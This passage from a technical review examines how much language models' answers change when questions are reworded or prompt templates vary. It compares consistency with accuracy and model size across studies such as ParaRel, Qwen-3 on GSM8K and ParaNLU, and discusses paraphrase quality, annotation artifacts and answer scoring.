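| DrQA | 715 | 693 | 40 | 22 |

On the ordinary set, BERT lost 40 correct answers, almost as many as BiDAF and nearly twice as many as DrQA. BERT was the most accurate model but seems not to have been the most robust, though the evidence is weak. The paper gives accuracy gaps but not flip rates. If about 10 percent of each model's answers had switched between right and wrong, the 18-answer difference between BERT and DrQA would have a standard error of about 15.

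On the adversarial set, BERT lost the fewest correct answers and BiDAF the most. Gan and Ng attribute the losses to string matching, in which a model looks for an answer of the right type near words from the question. BERT seems to have relied on this less than BiDAF, but a difference of 11 answers on 56 questions is only borderline evidence. The four-answer difference between BERT and DrQA could easily be due to chance.

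Consistency on ParaRel may not carry over to question answering. Elazar and colleagues trained a version of BERT to be more consistent on ParaRel, but after fine-tuning on SQuAD, it did no better than ordinary BERT on Gan and Ng's questions.

### Rewordings that the model itself accepts

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested six transformers fine-tuned on MNLI, an NLI dataset. For each problem that a model got right, they used the language model Flan-T5 to reword the hypothesis, for example changing "Sweat built up upon his face" to "The sweat had built up on his face". They collected five rewordings per problem, keeping only those for which the tested model predicted that the rewording and the original entailed each other. Two annotators checked 100 pairs and marked 99 percent as equivalent.

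The relaxed fooling rate is the share of problems for which at least one of the five rewordings changed the model's label. It averaged 12.9 percent on MNLI. Arakelyan and colleagues describe this as a 12.9 percent loss of performance, but that is the loss only if the model is always given the worst of the five rewordings. For one rewording picked at random, the loss could be from 2.6 to 12.9 percent.

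Each model's fooling rate comes from its own set of rewordings, so the six models weren't tested on quite the same inputs. The filter also drops any rewording that a model fails to recognize as equivalent, and those rewordings may be the most likely to change its answer.

Arakelyan and colleagues used only problems that a model had answered correctly so that differences in accuracy wouldn't affect the comparison. This doesn't fully remove the effect. It follows from the definition of PVAP that, for a model with accuracy A, the share of right answers that a single rewording would change is

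PVAP × (1 − A).

If two models have the same PVAP, the one that makes twice as many errors will therefore change twice as large a share of its right answers. Dividing each model's fooling rate by its error rate roughly adjusts for this. The ratio isn't a PVAP, and it can exceed 1 because the answer to each problem has five chances to change.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | MNLI fooling rate | MNLI ratio | SNLI accuracy | SNLI fooling rate | SNLI ratio |
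|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 91.4% | 11.5% | 1.34 | 88.5% | 14.7% | 1.28 |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.3% | 11.5% | 1.33 | 88.9% | 13.4% | 1.20 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6% | 11.6% | 1.22 | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.10 |
| BART-large | 90.1% | 12.4% | 1.25 | 87.6% | 15.5% | 1.25 |
| DeBERTa-base | 88.8% | 13.8% | 1.23 | 84.4% | 17.0% | 1.09 |
| DistilBART | 87.2% | 16.8% | 1.31 | 84.4% | 23.7% | 1.52 |

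BART is a transformer that learns to restore damaged text, and DistilBART is a smaller model trained to imitate it. SNLI is another NLI dataset, which these models were not trained on.

On MNLI, fooling rates fell as accuracy rose, without exception, though the top three models are too close to separate. The ratios don't follow this order and all fall between 1.22 and 1.34, so the less accurate models changed their answers more often by about as much as would be expected from their error rates.

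On SNLI, DeBERTa-base and DistilBART were equally accurate, but DistilBART's fooling rate was almost 7 points higher. With more than 8,000 problems per model, chance can't explain a gap this large. Arakelyan and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, loses some of the knowledge needed to handle rewording. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that distillation could reduce robustness to distribution shift.

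The models did much worse on Adversarial NLI. In its second round, their accuracy was between 27 and 35 percent, close to the rate for guessing among three labels, and their fooling rates were between 43 and 57 percent. RoBERTa had the lowest accuracy but also the lowest fooling rate. When accuracy is this close to chance, many correct answers are lucky guesses, so neither ranking is strong evidence of how well the models handle wording.

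### How the orders compare

Only the direct tests rank the models by consistency. For SQuAD, the table ranks models by how few correct answers they lost, which is a weaker measure. All rankings run from best to worst.

| Test | Models | Accuracy order | Consistency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Seven pretrained encoders | BERT-large with whole-word masking, BERT-large, BERT-base, RoBERTa-large, ALBERT-xxlarge, RoBERTa-base, ALBERT-base | BERT-large, BERT-large with whole-word masking, BERT-base, RoBERTa-large, RoBERTa-base and ALBERT-xxlarge (tied), ALBERT-base |
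| SQuAD, ordinary rewordings | BERT and two recurrent models | BERT, BiDAF, DrQA | DrQA, BERT, BiDAF |
| SQuAD, adversarial rewordings | BERT and two recurrent models | BERT, BiDAF, DrQA | BERT, DrQA, BiDAF |
| MNLI, reworded hypotheses | Six fine-tuned transformers | DeBERTa-xlarge, DeBERTa-large, RoBERTa-large, BART-large, DeBERTa-base, DistilBART | The same |
| SNLI, reworded hypotheses | Six fine-tuned transformers | DeBERTa-large, DeBERTa-xlarge, BART-large, RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa-base, DistilBART | DeBERTa-large, DeBERTa-xlarge, RoBERTa-large, BART-large, DeBERTa-base, DistilBART |

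Ranking the models by accuracy and by consistency gives the same order on MNLI and nearly the same order on ParaRel and SNLI, where only models with similar accuracy tie or change places. The two rankings agree less on SQuAD, the only one of these tests with recurrent models. The encoders' ranks also change between tests. BERT was more accurate and more consistent than RoBERTa on ParaRel, but slightly behind it on both measures on PaRTE. A model's accuracy on a task is therefore a better guide to its consistency on that task than its results on other benchmarks.

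## Are larger language models less sensitive to wording?

Comparing small and large models from the same family comes closer to isolating the effect of size than comparing BERT with GPT-3, because models in a family share most of their design and training. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, using LLaMA, a family of GPT-style models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

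They tested the models on a revised version of ParaRel, the set of fill-in statements that Elazar and colleagues had used on BERT. They removed duplicated and contradictory facts from the original, which had, for example, named both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD. The revised version has 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Facts right in every pattern | Consistency on the other facts |
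|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% | 44% |
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% | 48% |
| LLaMA 13B | 70% | 68% | 39% | 48% |
| LLaMA 33B | 75% | 70% | 42% | 48% |
| LLaMA 65B | 75% | 71% | 43% | 49% |
| Atlas-base | 80% | 74% | 42% | 55% |
| Atlas-large | 81% | 77% | 47% | 57% |

The last column follows from the two before it, because a model that gets a fact right in every pattern is fully consistent on that fact. The paper does not report this column.

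From 7 to 65 billion parameters, LLaMA's consistency rose by 4 points, or about one point for each doubling in size. The share of facts it got right in every pattern rose by 7 points, while its consistency on the remaining facts hardly changed. So the larger models were more consistent because they got more facts right in every pattern. Some of those facts may have gone from right in most patterns to right in all of them, which would be a gain in robustness as well as accuracy. The remaining facts also differ between models, and those left for the larger models are probably harder.

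Atlas improved consistency another way, by looking up passages before answering, in this case 20 from Wikipedia per query. Atlas-base was more consistent than the largest LLaMA, although it has only 330 million parameters, about a 200th as many. Without the passages, its consistency fell to 60 percent, level with BERT-large, but Atlas was not trained to work without them. ParaRel's facts are entries from the database Wikidata with matching Wikipedia abstracts, so this test suits a model that can search Wikipedia.

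### Six sizes of Qwen-3

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 newer models on harder tasks. Six are from the Qwen-3 family and have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, following cues such as reordering the clauses or using a casual tone. The researchers dropped any rewording that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original. They kept each of the others only if GPT-4.1-mini judged the meaning to be the same and an NLI model classified each version as entailing the other. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, this left about eight rewordings per problem.

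| Parameters | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Loss in points | Problems with conflicting answers | P_C | PVAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.7% | 58.3% | 4.4 | 47.6% | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 1.7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.7 | 31.7% | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 4B | 90.8% | 85.6% | 5.2 | 23.1% | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 8B | 93.2% | 87.0% | 6.3 | 20.8% | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 14B | 94.6% | 89.0% | 5.6 | 17.2% | 0.91 | 0.46 |
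| 32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 5.4 | 16.5% | 0.91 | 0.46 |

P_C here is 1 minus the reported probability that two random wordings differ in correctness, and PVAP follows from P_C and average accuracy.

Whether larger models are less sensitive to wording depends on the measure. The loss in accuracy does not shrink with size, and the largest model loses slightly more than the smallest. The rate of conflicting answers falls by more than half in every version the paper gives, although the figures are inconsistent. Other tables in the paper imply a fall from 41 to 11 percent, or from about 65 to 29 percent. PVAP stays level because the variance between wordings falls about as fast as the total variance. The 32B model would change its answers far less often than the 0.6B model, but no less often than we would expect from its lower error rate.

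Flips from right to wrong follow the same pattern. Faghih and colleagues counted how often a model answered the original wording correctly but its most common result across the rewordings was wrong. The share fell from 16.0 percent at 0.6B to 7.9 percent at 1.7B, and was between 2.5 and 3.5 percent for the four larger models. Divided by each model's error rate on the original wording, these shares range from 0.35 to 0.55, with no downward trend as size increases. Flips from wrong to right had no clear relation to size. They were most common at 4B, where rewording corrected 30 percent of the wrong answers, compared with about 20 percent for both the smallest and largest models.

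Qwen-3 models can also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. With reasoning switched on, the 0.6B model scored 84.0 percent on the original wording and 78.4 percent on average, with a P_C of 0.84. The 1.7B model performed almost the same without reasoning. Across all six sizes, PVAP with reasoning was between 0.43 and 0.49. On this test, a Qwen-3 model's accuracy predicts its consistency well, whether the accuracy comes from more parameters or longer reasoning.

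### Could faulty paraphrases explain the results?

All 13 models lost accuracy on GSM8K when the problems were reworded, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. If rewording only made answers fluctuate, gains and losses would roughly cancel. The similar losses in such different models suggest that errors in the rewordings may be the cause. If a rewording omits a condition or changes a quantity, the reference answer no longer fits, and every model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong.

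Faghih and colleagues had five people judge about 1,250 pairs of questions. The judges agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4 percent of the pairs from GSM8K and 94.6 percent from MATH-500, which contains competition problems. On the two sets of factual questions, they agreed on 96.9 percent of the pairs from SimpleQA and 98.0 percent from TruthfulQA. The researchers take this as confirmation that the rewordings preserve meaning.

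On GSM8K, the annotators disagreed with the checks on 7.6 percent of pairs, and the Qwen-3 models lost between 5.7 and 7.0 percent of their original accuracy. Faulty rewordings could therefore account for nearly the whole loss if most of the disputed pairs have different answers. They may not, because a rewording can drop a detail that doesn't affect the answer. With 380 pairs judged, the true rate of disagreement could also be anywhere from about 5 to 10 percent. But the losses are smaller where agreement is higher. On TruthfulQA, five of the 13 models scored slightly better on average across the wordings than on the original wording.

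Faults of this kind would also distort PVAP, and more so for strong models. A model's results on a faulty wording and a sound one differ only if it gets the sound one right, which a strong model usually does. After correction for the limited number of wordings per problem, PVAP is 0.53 for the 0.6B model and 0.51 for the 32B model. If 3 percent of all wordings were faulty and every model failed them, removing them would lower these figures to about 0.49 and 0.33. If 5 percent were faulty, removing them would lower the 32B model's PVAP to about 0.1. Sensitivity could therefore fall with model size even though the PVAP in the table is flat.

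Faghih and colleagues also ran a stricter check, in which a second language model had to agree that each rewording was equivalent. This raised agreement with the human judges on GSM8K to about 97.7 percent. For the stricter sets, the paper gives the mismatch rate between the result on the original wording and the majority result. Dividing that rate by the one expected if the two results were unrelated gives a rough adjustment for accuracy:

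| Parameters | Mismatch, one judge | Mismatch, GPT-5 as second judge | Adjusted, one judge | Adjusted, two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 1.7B | 11.4% | 10.8% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 4B | 5.7% | 5.1% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 8B | 4.8% | 4.2% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 14B | 3.3% | 2.8% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 32B | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Adding the second judge made little difference to the smallest model's mismatch rate but cut the largest model's by more than a quarter. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the instability does not depend on how strict the filter is. They are right that instability exists with either filter, but the effect of model size does seem to depend on strictness. With two judges, the adjusted rate falls from 0.41 for the smallest model to 0.24 for the largest, a difference of about three standard errors. With one judge, the difference could be due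 to chance.

The cleaner set of rewordings gives some evidence that larger Qwen-3 models are less sensitive to wording than their accuracy alone would imply, but it isn't conclusive, because the second judge may have rejected valid rewordings that happened to be difficult. A more direct check would be whether models of different sizes fail on the same rewordings. If they do, the rewordings themselves are probably causing the failures.

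One result on MATH-500 suggests such faults. With reasoning on, the 8B and 32B models answered every original problem correctly but averaged only about 97 percent across the wordings. P_C was 0.99, whereas randomly scattered errors would have given about 0.95, so most of the errors must belong to a few problems that the models failed in nearly every rewording. A flaw shared by all the rewordings of a problem would produce that pattern, as would an original that the models had memorized, but sensitivity to small changes in phrasing normally wouldn't.

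### Results on the other three benchmarks

On the original MATH-500 problems, without reasoning, the Qwen-3 models' accuracy rose from 58.9 percent at 0.6B to 92.5 percent at 32B. PVAP was between 0.26 and 0.31 for the three smaller models and between 0.14 and 0.23 for the three larger ones. This drop appears larger than the rise in accuracy alone would require, but each figure comes from fewer than 150 problems. PVAP is lower than on GSM8K, probably because more of the problems are too hard for a model to solve in any wording.

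TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and each answer counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Conflicting answers became less common as model size increased, though not steadily. They occurred on 41 percent of questions at 0.6B parameters, 47 percent at 4B and 26 percent at 32B.

SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and models can appear robust on them by often declining to answer. A low conflict rate on a test this hard is therefore weak evidence that a model recognizes equivalent questions. The 0.6B model got none of the original questions right and declined to answer 90 percent of them, and only 8 percent of questions received conflicting answers. The 1.7B model attempted more questions and had a conflict rate of 47 percent. The rate fell to 35 percent at 32B. Llama-3.1-8B declined 96 percent of the time and had a conflict rate of 4 percent.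 GPT-4.1 was by far the most accurate model, at 38 percent, yet it gave conflicting answers to 30 percent of questions.

### Rankings of 34 models

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) covers more models, 34 in all, and uses about 265,000 rewordings of questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each benchmark, it compares each model's score on the original questions with its scores on 1,000 random mixtures of original and reworded questions. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, 28 models did worse on the mixtures, five did about the same and one did better. Results on the other benchmarks were similar.

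The order of the models barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. But the order could stay the same even if the best model lost five points and the worst lost one, so a stable ranking doesn't show that stronger models lose less. The individual losses appear only in a plot, and the researchers do not test whether they shrink as accuracy rises.

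The researchers compare accuracy with consistency, measured as the share of questions a model answers the same way in all six wordings. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.51, so more accurate models tended to be less consistent. Among larger models, it was +0.79. The researchers suggest that weak models may repeat one answer because they capture little of the question's meaning, but add that this doesn't explain why the most consistent models are also the most often wrong.

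Six of the smaller models, from BLOOM with 560 million parameters to a Mistral model with 12 billion, have almost identical scores on the six benchmarks: about 22, 25, 23, 27, 22 and 25 percent. Such different models could hardly match this closely unless they all chose the same option number nearly every time. With four options, that would give near-perfect consistency but only about 25 percent accuracy, which would pull down the smaller group's correlation. The larger group has no such models, and its correlation is positive partly because high accuracy limits how often answers can conflict, so neither correlation isolates an effect of size.

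The researchers checked their rewordings less than Faghih and colleagues did. They take the equal average accuracy on the first and fifth rewordings as a sign of quality, but accuracy would also be equal if both were equally flawed. They plan manual checks as future work. They also told the paraphrasing model, GPT-4o mini, to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", which could have altered some questions. The questions in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, are unfinished passages for which a model has to choose the right continuation, so completing the passage could change the task.

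The same researchers also asked models to reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. For most of the models that could do this, accuracy rose by less than 3 percent and consistency dropped by about 7 percent, but Qwen-3's reasoning mode improved both. Qwen-3's developers trained it to reason at length, whereas many of the 34 models produced faulty steps when asked to reason step by step.

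### Size and accuracy on RoParQ

Choi (2025) created RoParQ, a multiple-choice benchmark with three wordings of each question: the original, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choi tested ten models on it, including small and large members of three families. During selection, a model saw every wording with the answer options in eight orders. This keeps a preference for, say, the first option from being mistaken for sensitivity to wording.

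To measure consistency, Choi computes a model's accuracy on each of the three wordings, takes the standard deviation of the three figures, and averages this over all questions. The published score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that average. Converting it back gives a spread in percentage points, where a smaller spread means more consistent performance:

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: spread | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: spread |
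|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 22.0 | 73.8% | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.9% | 10.7 | 86.3% | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 88.2% | 10.4 | 93.4% | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% | 15.8 | 34.4% | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 85.5% | 11.5 | 89.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% | 13.9 | 94.2% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.6% | 11.4 | 93.5% | 6.1 |

Choi concludes that robustness generally increases with the number of parameters. However, the way the benchmark was made inflates the largest gain in the table, from Llama-3.1-8B to 70B. Choi kept a question only if Llama-3.1-8B answered one or two of its three wordings correctly in all eight orders, so this model is inconsistent on every question. Almost any other model would look more consistent on the same questions.

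The selection did not involve the other two families. In both, the larger model was more consistent than the smaller one on general knowledge. In mathematics, Mistral again improved with size, but the 30B Qwen model was less consistent than the 4B one and slightly less accurate. The Qwen comparison isn't a clean test of size, because the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

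In these results, consistency is more closely related to accuracy than to size. Without Llama-3.1-8B, the other six models in the table rank in the same order by accuracy and by consistency, both for general knowledge and for mathematics. This agrees with the Qwen-3 results on GSM8K. The matching rankings don't show whether a model is more robust than its accuracy requires, and the published averages are not enough to calculate PVAP.

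### Size and the prompt template

Two earlier studies of model size are often cited in discussions of wording, but much of their evidence concerns prompt templates. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models with 12 templates on four benchmarks, covering common sense, science, mathematics and programming. Its measure is the average difference in correctness between two templates for the same item. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, this equals 1 − P_C for two different templates.

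The paper's abstract describes larger models as more robust, but the detailed results are mixed. Llama3-70B was the least sensitive of the eight models tested, but the next least sensitive were InternLM2-7B and Llama3-8B, which are among the smallest. Three Qwen1.5 models were about equally sensitive, even though the largest had ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

Size mattered more once the prompt contained solved examples. Zhuo and colleagues tested four Qwen1.5 models, from 7 to 110 billion parameters, with zero to seven examples. Without examples, all four were similarly sensitive on the common-sense questions. The first example reduced sensitivity the most, and as more were added, the larger models became more robust than the smaller ones. Examples clarify what a template leaves open, such as the format of the answer, and larger models may make better use of them. It isn't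 clear that examples would help as much when the question itself changes.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, conclude that adding parameters does not necessarily reduce sensitivity. Their index measures how much the log-probability of a model's response changes when one version of the prompt replaces another, divided by the number of tokens in the response. If the probability of a one-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the change is about 0.41. Like KL divergence, the index can be high even when the answer stays the same, so findings about it don't apply directly to flip rates.

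The eight models in the main comparison all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the differences between them can't be due to size. The comparison does show that changing the template and changing the wording can have very different effects. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, the index was 1.11 across templates but only 0.11 across paraphrases. On open-ended instructions the order was reversed, with 0.15 for templates and 0.25 for paraphrases. A larger model could therefore be less sensitive to one kind of change but not the other.

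### Models released in 2026

There is little evidence on newer models. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two K2-Horizon models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reworded each problem, and a second model checked that the quantities and the answer were unchanged. After rewording, the 375-billion-parameter model went from 27 correct answers to 26, and the 7-billion-parameter model went from 24 to 21. The smaller model lost two more problems than the larger one, but with only 30 problems that difference could easily be chance. These are also net changes, so they could hide problems that went from wrong to right and others that went from right to wrong.

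Leang and colleagues then ran both models inside a system that turns each answer into a formal statement and keeps correcting the work until a proof passes a computer check. Each model solved all 30 problems in both wordings, so rewording made no difference to accuracy.

None of these studies tests the strongest models of 2026 on reworded questions. Leang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 only on the original problems, and Faghih and colleagues used GPT-5 only to judge rewordings. Claude Opus 5 solved all 30 of the original AIME problems, so rewording them could reveal little beyond the occasional error. At 99 percent accuracy, P_C is at least 0.98 no matter how sensitive a model is to wording. To find out whether the strongest models are still sensitive, researchers would need to reword problems that these models often get wrong.

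## How much of the measured inconsistency comes from the test itself?

Some of the changed answers in these tests may come from how researchers built the paraphrases or scored the replies. Machine-written paraphrases probably make models look more consistent than human-written ones would, but rigid scoring makes them look less consistent. Models look less consistent too if they have memorized a benchmark's original questions and the test compares those questions with rewordings. They may also rely on words that happen to give the label away, and change their answer when a paraphrase removes those words.

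### Human and machine paraphrases

ParaNLU contains 7,782 human paraphrases and 7,295 machine paraphrases of the same 1,000 problems. Srikanth and colleagues produced the machine paraphrases with two programs. One program, QCPG, has settings for how far a paraphrase should move from the original in words, structure and meaning, and the researchers pooled its output over many settings. The other, a GPT-3 model, received ten of the human paraphrases as examples and wrote nine versions of each sentence. A researcher checked all the results by hand and kept those that preserved the label, as with the human paraphrases. However, the human writers saw the whole problem, while the programs received only the sentence to reword.

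On three of the four sources, RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine paraphrases than on the human ones. The exception was δ-SOCIAL. Bucket size explains very little of this, because the buckets hold 7.3 machine paraphrases and 7.8 human ones on average. The human paraphrases did, however, move further from the original sentences:

| Source | Change in words: machine | Change in words: human | Change in structure: machine | Change in structure: human | Similarity in meaning: machine | Similarity in meaning: human |
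|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-NLI | 25.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 26.8 | 74.3 | 64.0 |
| δ-SNLI | 24.1 | 34.4 | 18.5 | 24.6 | 76.3 | 67.4 |
| δ-ATOMIC | 30.4 | 36.9 | 19.2 | 22.4 | 66.7 | 58.7 |
| δ-SOCIAL | 30.8 | 40.0 | 22.2 | 24.5 | 70.1 | 60.1 |

The first measure counts the character edits needed to turn one sentence's words into the other's, ignoring word order. The second compares the upper levels of the two sentences' parse trees. The third is the score from BLEURT, a model trained to rate similarity in meaning.

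Srikanth and colleagues suggest that models handle program-generated paraphrases better because these are simpler and more familiar. Programs tend to use common phrases, so they are unlikely to change "spraying the car" to "sprinkling the automobile". The researchers attribute the δ-SOCIAL exception to its lack of premises, which gives human writers less context. The table partly fits this explanation. Human writers changed the words on δ-SOCIAL about as much as on the other sources, but they exceeded programs in structural change by the smallest margin of the four. With only four sources, this could easily be a coincidence.

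Label-preserving paraphrases can add small details, so the lower similarity scores may mean that some of the extra inconsistency on the human set comes from differences in meaning. A separate check suggests that this isn't the main cause. An NLI model judged whether each paraphrase and its original entailed each other, and the machine paraphrases passed only 3 to 4 percent more often than the human ones.

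PaRTE and most of the tests of large language models use machine paraphrases, so their flip rates are probably lower than they would be with human paraphrases. Automatic filters may lower the rates further. Srikanth and colleagues tried checking their own paraphrases with NLI models, but the models were too strict and rejected valid rewordings. Faghih and colleagues, who used such a filter, describe their results as conservative lower bounds on instability. That holds only if few of the rewordings changed the correct answer, since those that did would raise the measured inconsistency. It is safer to treat PaRTE's results as a lower bound, because the researchers checked its items by hand.

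The bias could also affect comparisons between encoders. A pretrained model is trained on far more text than a BiLSTM, so it may handle the common phrasings in machine paraphrases more easily. If so, these paraphrases would exaggerate the advantage of pretraining. Srikanth and colleagues compared the two sets of paraphrases only with RoBERTa, so the size of this effect, if there is one, is unknown.

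### Words that give the label away

Crowd workers who write test items tend to develop habits, such as using "no" or "nothing" in sentences meant to contradict a premise. Researchers call these patterns annotation artifacts. If a model changes its answer because a paraphrase removed such a word, the inconsistency reflects a flaw in the dataset that the model has learned.

A partial-input test looks for artifacts by hiding part of each problem. For the defeasible problems, Srikanth and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on the updates alone, without the premise or hypothesis. In principle, nobody can tell whether "The man got a discount" strengthens a hypothesis without knowing the hypothesis, so a model that beats chance must be using clues in the updates. Earlier work had found that such models beat chance by at least 10 percent on this dataset.

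The researchers then split the ParaNLU problems into two groups. If the partial-input model got the original update right, they treated the problem as likely to contain an artifact. If it got the update wrong, they treated the problem as unlikely to contain one. Finally, they measured how consistent the ordinary RoBERTa model, which sees the whole problem, was on each group. PVAP follows from their corrected figures:

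| Source | Artifact likely? | Accuracy | P_C | PVAP | P_C, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-SNLI | Yes | 85.8% | 91.4% | 0.35 | 74.7% |
| δ-SNLI | No | 79.6% | 84.0% | 0.49 | 75.1% |
| δ-ATOMIC | Yes | 78.0% | 87.4% | 0.37 | 76.4% |
| δ-ATOMIC | No | 79.2% | 86.5% | 0.41 | 75.9% |
| δ-SOCIAL | Yes | 85.8% | 90.9% | 0.37 | 73.9% |
| δ-SOCIAL | No | 90.7% | 93.5% | 0.39 | 74.7% |

Much of the inconsistency remains in the group unlikely to contain artifacts, even though it should largely disappear there if artifacts were the cause. Without the correction, the two groups differ by less than one point of P_C on every source. With the correction, the group unlikely to contain artifacts has the higher PVAP on every source, although only the δ-SNLI gap is large. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that something beyond artifacts makes the model inconsistent.

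They also conclude that most artifacts do not survive paraphrasing, because the partial-input model's corrected accuracy in the first group fell from 100 percent on the originals to between 54 and 59 percent on the paraphrases. But its uncorrected accuracy on the paraphrases was still 77 to 82 percent, which suggests that most of the artifacts did survive. The corrected figures are probably each group's contribution to accuracy on the whole dataset, rather than accuracy within the group. On each source, the corrected figures for the two groups add up to between 62 and 67 percent, about what a partial-input model would score on the whole dataset.

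The second group also contains clues, which matters for the main result. The partial-input model was right on only 21 to 29 percent of the paraphrases in this group, far less than guessing would give. Many of these updates must therefore contain clues that point to the wrong label, and a model might well be inconsistent when such a clue conflicts with the rest of the problem. A cleaner comparison would use problems on which the partial-input model favored no label. The experiment rules out the simple explanation that models lose the right answer when a paraphrase removes a helpful word, but it doesn't rule out every effect of artifacts.

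### Scoring the replies

A classifier built on BERT outputs a label that can be scored directly, but a language model may reply "B", "Option B" or a sentence that explains the choice, and a scoring program must extract the answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* attributes much of the reported sensitivity to errors at this step. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and compared the usual scoring methods with using Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. Gemini was given the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and classified the two answers as matching or not.

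The three multiple-choice benchmarks were usually scored by log-likelihood. The program takes the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without reading a reply. This can go wrong if a template makes the model likely to begin its reply with something other than one of the options. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, was usually scored by word overlap, which gives "Fifty years" only half credit if the reference answer is "50 years".

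The largest change was for Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. It also fell for two older models, from 14.1 to 1.8 points for Llama-2-7B and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral-7B.

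Rankings of the models also became more stable. The next table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that both templates put the models in the same order:

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the usual scoring already treated equivalent expressions as equal, and the judge made no difference, so careful rules can work as well as a judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking still depended considerably on the template even with the judge. Every row except MATH compares only four models, so the correlation changes a lot when two closely ranked models swap places.

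For the multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing log-likelihood scoring with a judge changes the output being scored as well as the scoring method. Log-likelihood scoring uses the option probabilities, whereas the judge reads a reply that the model has written. The option probabilities may really be sensitive to the template even if the written replies are not, but that sensitivity makes no difference to someone who only reads the replies.

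### What stable accuracy leaves out

A small standard deviation in accuracy, like a small accuracy gap, can hide many changed answers. The study's own human check shows how many can remain. Three students judged the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. They measured agreement between templates with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and 1 minus this kappa is PVAP:

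| Benchmark | Model | Same result with all 12 templates | PVAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 0.23 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 0.28 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 0.33 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 0.27 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.21 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 0.21 |

Overall, 73 percent of the questions had the same result with every template. *Flaw or Artifact?* takes this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but the other 27 percent were answered correctly with some templates and wrongly with others. Some of these mixed results may come from disagreement among the students, particularly on NarrativeQA, where their judgments matched least well. But the students agreed almost perfectly on ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, where 14 and 20 percent of the questions, respectively, still had mixed results.

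These figures are compatible with Gemma-2's tiny standard deviation. At 90 percent accuracy and a PVAP of 0.23, two randomly chosen templates would give different results on about 4 percent of questions. If all templates were equally good, those differences would mostly cancel, and accuracy on a 1,000-question test would vary by about 0.5 points between templates. Better scoring removed the large swings in Gemma-2's accuracy, but individual answers still depended on the template.

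Using a judge also adds a source of error. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that gives judges the same task in two wordings, notes that a judge can give different verdicts even when the prompt is identical. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as judge barely changed the results for most models on ARC-Challenge, but it lowered the standard deviation for Gemini's own answers from 2.0 points to 0.5.

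### From templates to reworded questions

The templates change only the text around the question. On SimpleQA, eleven of the twelve put a sentence in front of it, such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question." A model can answer without using that sentence, so stable answers across these templates are weak evidence that its answers would stay stable if the question itself were reworded.

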